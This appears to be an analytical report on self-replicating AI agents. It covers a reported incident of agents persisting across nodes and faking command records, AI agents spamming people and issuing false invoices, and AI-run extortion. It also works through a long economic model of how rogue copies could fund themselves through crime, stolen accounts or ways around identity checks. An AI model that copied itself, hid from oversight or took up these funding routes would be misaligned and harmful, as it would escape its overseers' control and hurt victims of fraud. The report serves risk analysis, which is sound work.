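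Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes control software that moved itself between public services. The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast quoted the company's technical report on a "self-respawning fleet across 11 nodes", which would have survived the deletion of individual programs. Hugging Face says it removed the intruders' foothold and rebuilt the affected machines.

The attack also relied on a company's model, which is a weak point for any agent. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the attack faded. The investigators could not find out why the agents stopped. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

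The behavior of these agents somewhat qualifies Rohlf's point about deterrence. Prison meant nothing to them, but the scorer they imagined influenced much of what they did. One agent gave up a risky experiment because it saw little to gain and estimated a more than 10% chance of ruining its own submission. Agents that believed they had already failed took more risks. So a threat can influence an AI agent if it concerns something the agent is trying to achieve. But defenders would have to know what that is, and an agent with nothing left to lose would be as hard to deter as a person in the same position.

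Cotra (2026) draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writing that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. At the end of August, she expected that leading agents would probably be able, within six months, to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. These agents could then recruit newer models and interfere with the systems meant to detect them. They might gain real power as the company, and later governments, handed more of their work to AI.

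This route to serious harm has no counterpart in the history of worms, because it depends on what people entrust to AI and hardly at all on how many machines a program has infected. It also requires several steps, and the July incident is direct evidence for only the early ones. A reader of Cotra's post suggested a simpler description, in which the agents were trying very hard to complete a task and found that hiding information helped. That description is probably accurate, but it still leaves a risk, because agents trying to complete a task could also find that copying themselves helps.

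### Selection without goals

Replicators can also become harder to remove even if no human or AI intends it. If copies differ, pass on their differences and spread at different rates, the ones that spread best become common, whatever their original purpose. Podcast host Dwarkesh Patel expects badly secured computers to select in this way for AI systems that can survive and spread.

The growth equation can be used to estimate how fast this selection could work. In the earlier example, the AI population has levelled off and the average infection lasts ten days. A variant that spreads 20% faster would grow about 2% a day relative to the others. Starting from one copy in a thousand, it would make up half the population after about a year. A variant that spreads no faster but stays on each machine for twelve and a half days instead of ten would do equally well. Selection therefore favours staying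 hidden as much as spreading quickly, and it works against payloads that get a copy noticed.

Some evidence suggests that programs can evolve in this way. In 1990 the ecologist Thomas Ray released a self-copying program of 80 instructions into Tierra, a simulated computer that introduced random errors. Parasites that nobody had written soon appeared. They were only 45 instructions long and reproduced by using their neighbours' code. But Ray had designed Tierra so that altered programs often still worked.

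Ordinary machine code is much more brittle. A random change usually breaks a program, so malware has hardly evolved by itself. Polymorphic viruses change how their code looks but not what it does. The closest thing to natural evolution happens when a virus accidentally infects a worm's file and the two then spread together. In 2012 the antivirus company Bitdefender found about 40,000 such hybrids in a collection of ten million infected files. People made nearly all the other improvements. Mirai, for example, has many descendants because programmers kept changing its published code, and selection favored the versions that spread best.

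AI agents could supply the variation that malware lacks. Changing a sentence in an agent's notes rarely stops the agent from working, and later copies can read what earlier ones wrote. Useful methods spread this way during the OpenAI incident. One agent posted a technique for making its record show a different command from the one it had run, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contain signs that agents used it. Because the agents chose to adopt it, this was closer to people learning from one another than to natural selection.

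Harmful habits might spread by the same route. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cites 2026 work by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which found the risk easy to mitigate for now. It also points to a variant in which the influence travels through hidden associations in ordinary text, which would be much harder to filter out.

Copies of one model may also be too similar for selection to have much effect. When Anthropic started 30 agents at once on the same programming project, 18 independently chose the same name for their branch of the code. This similarity would help defenders, because a countermeasure that worked on one copy would probably work on most others.

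Selection also depends on new infections replacing old ones. On neglected devices, infections last about two years, as Conficker's did. At that rate, in a population that had stopped growing, the variant that spreads 20% faster would need around 70 years to go from one copy in a thousand to half of all copies. Changes that agents make deliberately could spread within days. For the next few years, what AI systems are trying to do is therefore likely to matter much more than how selection might change them.

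## What the ability to earn money adds

An AI system that could earn money would not have to break into computers to run its copies, because it could rent them. No worm or botnet is known to have done this by itself. But malware has earned money for its makers for about twenty years, and those earnings give a rough idea of how many copies a replicating AI could pay for.

### What malware earns

In spring 2008, American researchers measured what a botnet earns from spam. They took over about 1.5% of the Storm botnet's traffic and changed the links in its advertisements for an online pharmacy, so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless imitation of the shop. This part of Storm sent almost 350 million of the emails in 26 days, and 28 people tried to buy something. Their purchases would have totaled $2,731.88, or about nine cents for each of the roughly 31,000 infected machines that sent the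 emails.

The researchers estimated that the whole botnet could earn $3.5 million a year from pharmacy spam if it sent continuously, but they warned against generalising from one campaign. They also noted that spammers for hire charged just under $80 per million messages. At that price, sending the campaign's emails would have cost more than $25,000, about nine times the sales they generated, so Storm's owners were probably advertising for themselves.

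Malware can also earn money without customers by mining cryptocurrency. Mining computers compete to solve puzzles that keep the currency's records secure, and the winners receive new coins. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) examined about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019. Mining malware needs an address to receive its coins, and many of the groups that share mining work publish what they pay to each address, so the researchers could look up the criminals' income.

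One study found 2,235 campaigns that had mined the cryptocurrency Monero. Together they had received at least 4.37% of all Monero in circulation, worth about $58 million when the payments were made. One campaign earned about $20 million, and the top ten mined more than all the others combined. About 90% of campaigns mined fewer than 100 coins, worth roughly $8,000 at the average price. The study counted payments, not infected machines, so it doesn't give earnings per machine.

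WannaCry earned little for its size. Estimates of its ransom income range from about $140,000 to $250,000, depending partly on the bitcoin price used. Even the higher figure is about a dollar for each of the 230,000 infected machines. If Halstead and Righetti are right that the worm did about $1 billion in damage, it did about $4,000 in damage for every dollar it collected, using the higher income estimate.

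Criminals earn far more when they choose their victims. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how the gang CL0P attacked users of a file-transfer product in early 2021. CL0P used an exploit that reportedly sold for a few hundred thousand dollars to steal data from more than 100 organisations, then threatened to publish it. Coveware, which helps victims respond to extortion, estimates that about a quarter of them paid and that the gang probably made tens of millions of dollars. On that estimate, CL0P made at least forty times as much from about 100 organisations as WannaCry did from 230,000 machines. Anyone with a good exploit therefore has a strong reason not to put it in a worm.

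Ransomware and theft now bring in much more money than spam or mining did. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury's financial-crime office, counted more than $2.1 billion in ransomware payments from 2022 to 2024, peaking at about $1.1 billion in 2023. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis put the 2025 total at $820 million, down from $892 million in 2024, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The 2025 figure may rise above $900 million as Chainalysis identifies more payments.

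Cryptocurrency theft brings in even more. Fortune (2025) reports that North Korea stole $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. That was roughly 40% of the amount stolen that year, implying a total of about $3.5 billion. In the first half of 2026, hackers took more than $1 billion from cryptocurrency projects, nearly $600 million of it for North Korea, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026).

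The table shows how many AI copies each income could pay for, assuming that a copy costs $48 a day to run, which is the price of one high-end GPU at $2 an hour.

| Source of income | Income per year | Copies it could keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Storm's pharmacy spam, 2008 | $3.5 million | 200 |
| Monero-mining malware, 2014–2019 | About $12 million | 700 |
| Ransomware, 2025 | $820 million | 47,000 |
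| Cryptocurrency theft, 2025 | About $3.5 billion | 200,000 |

An AI would have to take over a whole market to reach these numbers, so they are closer to ceilings than to forecasts.

### When copies can pay for more copies

A botnet's income goes to people, who mostly spend it on themselves. They reinvest some of it: many mining gangs pay other criminals to install their malware, and CL0P may have bought its exploit. But an AI whose only goal was to copy itself could spend everything it earned on making more copies.

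Whether such a population grows depends on three amounts:

- r is what one copy earns per day.
- c is what it costs to run for a day.
- K is what it costs to set up another copy, including accounts, deposits and failed attempts.

Each copy has r − c left over at the end of the day. If all of that goes into new copies, the population grows each day by

(r − c) / K.

Suppose a copy of an AI earns $60 a day, costs $48 a day to run and needs $200 to set up another copy. It saves $12 a day, which is 6% of the setup cost, so the population grows by 6% a day and doubles in about 11.6 days. Starting from one copy, it would reach 75,000, roughly the number of machines that Slammer infected, in just over six months, without taking over anyone's computer. If competition pushed earnings down to $48 a day, growth would stop.

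In 2025 the cheaper providers rented out Nvidia's H100, a chip that can run a fairly large model, for about $2 to $3 an hour, so $48 a day is at the low end. The other two amounts are invented for illustration, and the next table shows how much the result depends on them.

| Earnings per day | Running cost per day | Setup cost | Growth per day | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $96 | $48 | $200 | 24% | 2.9 days |
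| $60 | $48 | $200 | 6% | 11.6 days |
| $60 | $48 | $1,000 | 1.2% | 58 days |
| $54 | $48 | $200 | 3% | 23 days |
| $48 | $48 | $200 | 0 | Never |
| $60 | $60 | $200 | 0 | Never |

A rise in the GPU price from $2 to $2.50 an hour, as in the last row, is enough to stop growth. The surplus is a small difference between two larger amounts, so a modest change in either has a large effect on it.

The formula assumes that the copies spend their whole surplus on copying. An AI that copied itself to finish some other task would also spend money on that task. If only a tenth of the surplus went into copies, the population in the first example would take 116 days to double.

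The formula also leaves out the removal of copies. A copy that saves $12 a day needs about 17 days to pay for a $200 successor. If cloud companies or banks shut copies down after less than 17 days on average, the population shrinks. The same condition applies to worms, but patching doesn't help here. The computer's owner may also be slow to act, because a copy that pays its bills looks like an ordinary customer.

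Irregular income is another problem. A copy with $200 in reserve can run for only four days without earning anything. Copies could pool their money to cover weeks of low income, but investigators would then have a single account to look for and freeze.

### What AI agents have earned

The longest-running test of an AI's ability to run a business is a small shop, mostly in Anthropic's offices, that Claude models have run since early 2025. The shop lost money at first. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, after the company switched to newer models, gave them better tools and made them check prices and delivery times before quoting.

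The models still needed a lot of help. People stocked the shelves, and a person had to check each purchase because Anthropic had not given the models a way to pay. Staff also kept talking them into bad decisions. In one case the models were ready to agree to a fixed price for a large delivery of onions the following January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Selling to friendly colleagues is an easy case, so these profits are weak evidence that an AI could support itself among strangers.

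Simulations suggest that the models have improved since. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, each model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. GPT-6 Astra leads the published ranking with an average final balance of about $15,500, followed by Claude Opus 5 with about $11,200. Even if all of Astra's balance were profit, it would be $42 a day, less than the cost of the GPU in the example. But a vending machine's sales are limited, so the low profit may reflect the type of business rather than the model's ability.

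Models have done much worse when they had to find real customers. In one 24-hour test, GPT 5.6 Sol took over a working phone app with 61 users, with instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It gained five users and no new revenue. Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* reports a loss of $447 and that the agent spent much of the day searching for a way to reach customers.

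The company then gave seven leading models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours. None earned anything, according to Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Grok 4.5 spammed about 780 job seekers whose addresses it had collected from an online forum. Qwen 3.8's providers blocked it for sending too many emails, so it began sending strangers invoices, totalling $12,431, for work it had not done. The researchers cancelled the invoices. Most of the agents chose to be inactive most of the time, and one did nothing for more than 40 hours in a row.

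The seven agents used about $2,800 worth of model time, or $133 per agent per day. This is nearly three times the $48 in the example, because they paid a company to run a leading model. An open-weight model on a rented GPU could be cheaper, but it might earn less.

The newest trial, run on Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, used stronger models, which had to think up businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece on 30 November. All 15 businesses lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A shop named Santa Picked Up made four sales and lost $177, and one offering same-day funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503.

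Three days is a very short time to judge a business, since most new companies run by people would also show a loss that early. The rules also banned unsolicited messages to potential customers, a ban that a replicating AI might ignore. Bottleneck Labs' agents did send such messages but earned nothing from them.

In a longer trial, Andon Labs gave an AI agent named Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease on a store in San Francisco, which opened in April 2026. The agent hired employees but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. In September, the store was "losing money fast", according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A store has to pay rent and wages, which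 a program on a server does not, so this failure is weaker evidence about software that sells only digital work.

Rohlf is more optimistic about what an AI could earn honestly. He lists freelance writing, programming, surveys, affiliate marketing and bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report security flaws. He argues that a few cents per job might be enough for a program that works around the clock, and that a single bounty can be worth tens of thousands of dollars. He thinks this income could also cover fine-tuning (adjusting an existing model for a narrow purpose), though probably not training new models.

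The business trials don't refute him, because starting a company is harder than freelancing or bounty hunting. An agent that starts a company has to create demand for its product, whereas a freelancer or bounty hunter looks for buyers who already exist. But the trials do show that doing work and getting paid for it take different skills. GPT 5.6 Sol made several useful changes to its app and still found no way to sell it.

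Rohlf's limit on training also depends on how many copies there are. A leading model can cost more than $100 million to train, which one copy saving $12 a day could never afford. 75,000 copies each saving that much would have $100 million in less than four months. It is harder to know whether 75,000 copies could all find work at $60 a day.

### Accounts and identity checks

To rent a server, a copy needs an account and a way to pay. Banks must verify their customers' identities, a process called "know your customer", and many cloud companies run their own checks. In UK AISI's RepliBench tests, published in April 2025, models could set up machines at cloud providers but struggled to pass these identity checks.

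The later business trials don't show whether this has changed, because the organisers opened the accounts. Andon Labs gave each of its 15 businesses an American bank account, a debit card, payment processing and web hosting. Bottleneck Labs gave GPT 5.6 Sol a bank account and a virtual Visa card. An AI that had escaped from its developer would have to get these things itself, and the trials don't account for the cost of doing so or the risk of failure.

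An AI could get around the checks in several ways. Anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without showing a document, and Rohlf suggests that an AI could keep its money in one. It could also use a stolen identity or pay a person to open accounts for it. Luna managed to hire staff, which makes paying a person plausible, although Luna had a real company behind it. Each method adds to K and gives investigators another lead.

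An AI using stolen accounts would avoid most of the cost as well as the checks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's access keys for an AI service and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The victim presumably paid for that use. A key like that would bring c close to zero for a replicating AI until somebody noticed, so theft of computing is a more immediate concern than an AI earning money legitimately. However, the AI would depend on a company that can cancel the key.

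### Crime as a source of income

Crime pays much better than legal work, and Rohlf accepts that it could in theory even pay for training new models. He calls the idea that replicating AI would turn to cybercrime "not an unreasonable" one. However, he bases his estimate on an average ransom of about $5 million in 2024, which is probably far too high for the market as a whole. FinCEN's figures work out to about $500,000 per incident, and Computing reports a median payment of nearly $60,000 in 2025.

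A $60,000 ransom would still keep a $48-a-day copy running for more than three years, or set up 300 copies at $200 each. The Bybit theft would have paid for 80,000 copies for a year. People who worry about self-funded AI can argue that it would not need a steady income, because one success could pay for thousands of failures. This is their best argument, and the data support its premise that criminal income is concentrated in a few large sums. Three hacks accounted for more than two-thirds of the money stolen in cryptocurrency thefts in 2025.

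AI agents already do much of the work in some crimes. Anthropic's report covers misuse of its models that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including an attack in which AI agents did nearly all the work. A suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In about 34 hours, the attackers also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations.

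Another attacker claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it was also extorting. The $7,000 would pay to run a copy for almost five months, which fits Rohlf's view that bounties could cover running costs. But people still chose the targets in these operations and reviewed what the agents had stolen. Anthropic describes AI that makes criminals more productive, and nothing in these cases suggests that an agent kept the money or used it to copy itself.

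A study of smart contracts comes closest to measuring r and c for a crime that an AI commits alone. A smart contract is a blockchain program that holds and moves money without anyone's approval, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one can take the money directly. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues reported a test in which two AI models examined 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. The test ran in a simulation, so nobody lost any money.

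Both models found the same two flaws, together worth $3,694. Finding them with GPT-5 cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $109 per flaw. The contracts came out over six months, so if GPT-5 had checked each one as it appeared, it would have earned about $20 a day and spent about $19.

Costs have fallen since. Xiao and colleagues found that the amount of text a Claude model had to process for each successful attack fell by 70% over four generations. They also expected attackers to save money by screening out contracts unlikely to have a flaw. Models from late 2026 would probably find more flaws at lower cost, so the narrow margin is a poor guide to what they could earn today.

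Other people were already looking for flaws like these two. A real attacker independently found one of them four days after the models did and took about $1,000. Someone else rescued the money put at risk by the other flaw and returned it to its owners. An AI that searched for such flaws would be competing with both thieves and volunteers, any of whom could be using the same model.

### Why earnings would fall as copies multiply

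The growth formula treats r as fixed, but the copies would compete for the same kinds of work. If a market pays M dollars a day and n copies share it equally, each earns M/n, and growth stops when n reaches M/c. The first table lists this limit, in copies, for four markets. A population that doubled every 11.6 days would approach its limit suddenly, because half of its copies would have appeared in the previous 11.6 days.

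Ransomware gangs claimed about 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024, but the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of about 28% (Trent, 2026, *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop*). Total payments fell by 8%, so the average income per claimed attack dropped by almost 40%. Some of the extra claims may have been false, since gangs have a reason to exaggerate. At one negotiating firm, the share of clients who paid fell below 21% in the third quarter of 2026.

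CL0P has run into the same problem. It repeated its method in a fifth campaign in late 2025, but Coveware judges that extortion based only on stolen data is losing its effect. In the early campaigns, victims barely knew how to assess what the gang had taken, and many saw paying as a practical way to end the incident.

There is also a glut of stolen access. According to The Record, the average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. Lower prices reduce what an AI could earn by breaking into networks and selling the access, but they help an AI that buys access to demand a ransom.

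In legal markets, the danger for a replicating AI is competition from honest companies. The market for honest work is far larger than the one for crime, so it could support many more copies at a given wage. But a legal business can rent the same model or a better one. It also has a bank account and a reputation, while a rogue copy loses its savings whenever someone discovers what it is. If companies use AI to offer the same work, they will push the price down towards their own costs. A rogue copy with higher costs would then run at a loss.

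That argument is strong for the long run but weaker for the next few years. Prices take time to fall, and until they do, a capable model might earn well from work still priced at human rates. Its best opportunity would come just after its release, especially if its weights were public and few companies had started using it. Competition also does little to limit theft, because a thief does not have to compete on price.

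Payment systems set a further limit, but an imperfect one. Blockchains are public, which let Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil add up the miners' income. Groups that share mining work sometimes ban addresses that seem to belong to botnets, and Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found criminals advising one another to stay below 2,000 machines to avoid a ban. Even so, criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). That figure measures money moved, not profit, but it shows that traceable payments often get through.

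Routine changes can also cut off income that depends on up-to-date software. Monero changed its mining method three times between April 2018 and March 2019, and each time miners had to update their programs. About 72% of the campaigns in the study were inactive after the first change and about 96% after the third. Many campaigns were short-lived anyway, so the changes cannot explain all of the inactivity. An AI would probably cope better, since updating a mining program is much easier than tasks that AI agents already complete.

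The malware record contains no case of self-funded growth, so a base rate taken from it leaves out this route and, in that respect, makes replicating AI look safer than it could become. So far the omission matters little, because no published trial has shown an AI agent that earns more than it costs while also opening its own accounts and paying its own bills. Under the formula, this might change with little warning, because a model that earns $47 a day can't sustain even one copy at a cost of $48, while one that earns $60 could fill a market within months.
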